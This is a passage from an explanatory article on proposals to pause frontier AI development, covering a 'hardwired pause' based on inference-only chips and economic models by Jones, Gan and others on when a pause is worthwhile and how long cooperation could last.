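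Some writers also doubt that a halt is becoming much harder politically, because people are increasingly worried about wages. The investor expects fear of job losses to create significant pressure for a strong pause, and financial losses to create moderate pressure to weaken it. The spread of AI through the economy could therefore increase support for a pause as well as opposition to it.

### The hardwired pause

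In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier AI and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing systems but are of no practical use for training new ones. As Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* explains, these chips would restrict certain operations required for training, and designers could make them run only approved models.

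*Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA de vanguardia*, by three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, describes how owners would phase out old chips as production of the new ones grew. Some of the new chips could have a single approved model built into their circuits. Such chips already exist, but buyers have little use for them while better models keep appearing. A pause would make them a better investment, so part of the industry could profit from it. An English version in Mint adds that researchers could still use training chips for declared projects under international supervision.

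The proposal addresses the problem in Gan's model, where a cheater can advance faster as the stock of chips grows. If the new chips cannot train frontier systems, a larger stock does not help the cheater. Countries would also find it harder to resume the race, because they would first have to build training chips again. A government might therefore refuse to join, because it could not respond quickly if a rival had hidden enough old chips.

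Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, and that violations on this scale would be hard to hide. But more efficient training would reduce the number of chips a violator needed, and Eichengreen and colleagues say the length of the pause would depend partly on this. They also warn that governments would need a fairly complete count of existing chips, and that companies with approved models could become privileged monopolies unless regulators stopped them. Chipmakers and governments would have to replace much of the world's AI hardware, so the proposal would burden the industry more than users.

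### Economic models of when to pause

The economist Charles Jones weighs faster growth against extinction in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the simplest version of his model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year, and society can switch it off permanently at any time. Continuing for another year is worthwhile as long as

v < g / d

Here g is the growth rate, d is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 today. With growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, society should stop when v reaches 10.

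The date depends on how much more people value life as they become richer. The table compares two common assumptions about how much people gain from extra consumption.

| Benefit from extra consumption | Consumption when society stops | Years of AI use | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly as people get richer | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| Falls faster | 1.6 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |

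If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, g / d would be 5, already below today's value of 6, so society should never start. A higher growth rate makes the stopping date later, which supports the argument that a pause becomes more expensive as AI improves. But wealth also makes survival more valuable, and a rising yearly risk would make the stopping date earlier. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI helps them live longer.

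Jones's simplest model covers a permanent worldwide halt, so it cannot show whether a temporary pause would help. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a 12-month pause at different points in AI development. A pause at the start adds 0.03 to the total danger because existing systems stay in use for longer, but it removes 0.20 later because compute grows during the pause and developers then spend less time at the more dangerous levels. At these low levels, the numbers are roughly probabilities. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the total danger because developers hold a more dangerous system while they wait and have fewer levels left to pass through quickly.

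This result assumes that advancing twice as fast creates no more than twice as much danger per month. If rapid progress is more dangerous than that, catching up after an early pause could also increase the risk. A hardwired pause would prevent most of the catching up, so its benefit would depend on what safety researchers learned during the pause.

Rising costs and the results in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* both favour an early pause, but Gan's model suggests it may not last long enough. Gan examines one proposal for the United States and China to pause in 2035 and resume in 2040. In Gan's main example, cooperation lasts less than a third of that time, so the two governments would need much cheaper monitoring or some way to stop their stock of training chips from growing.
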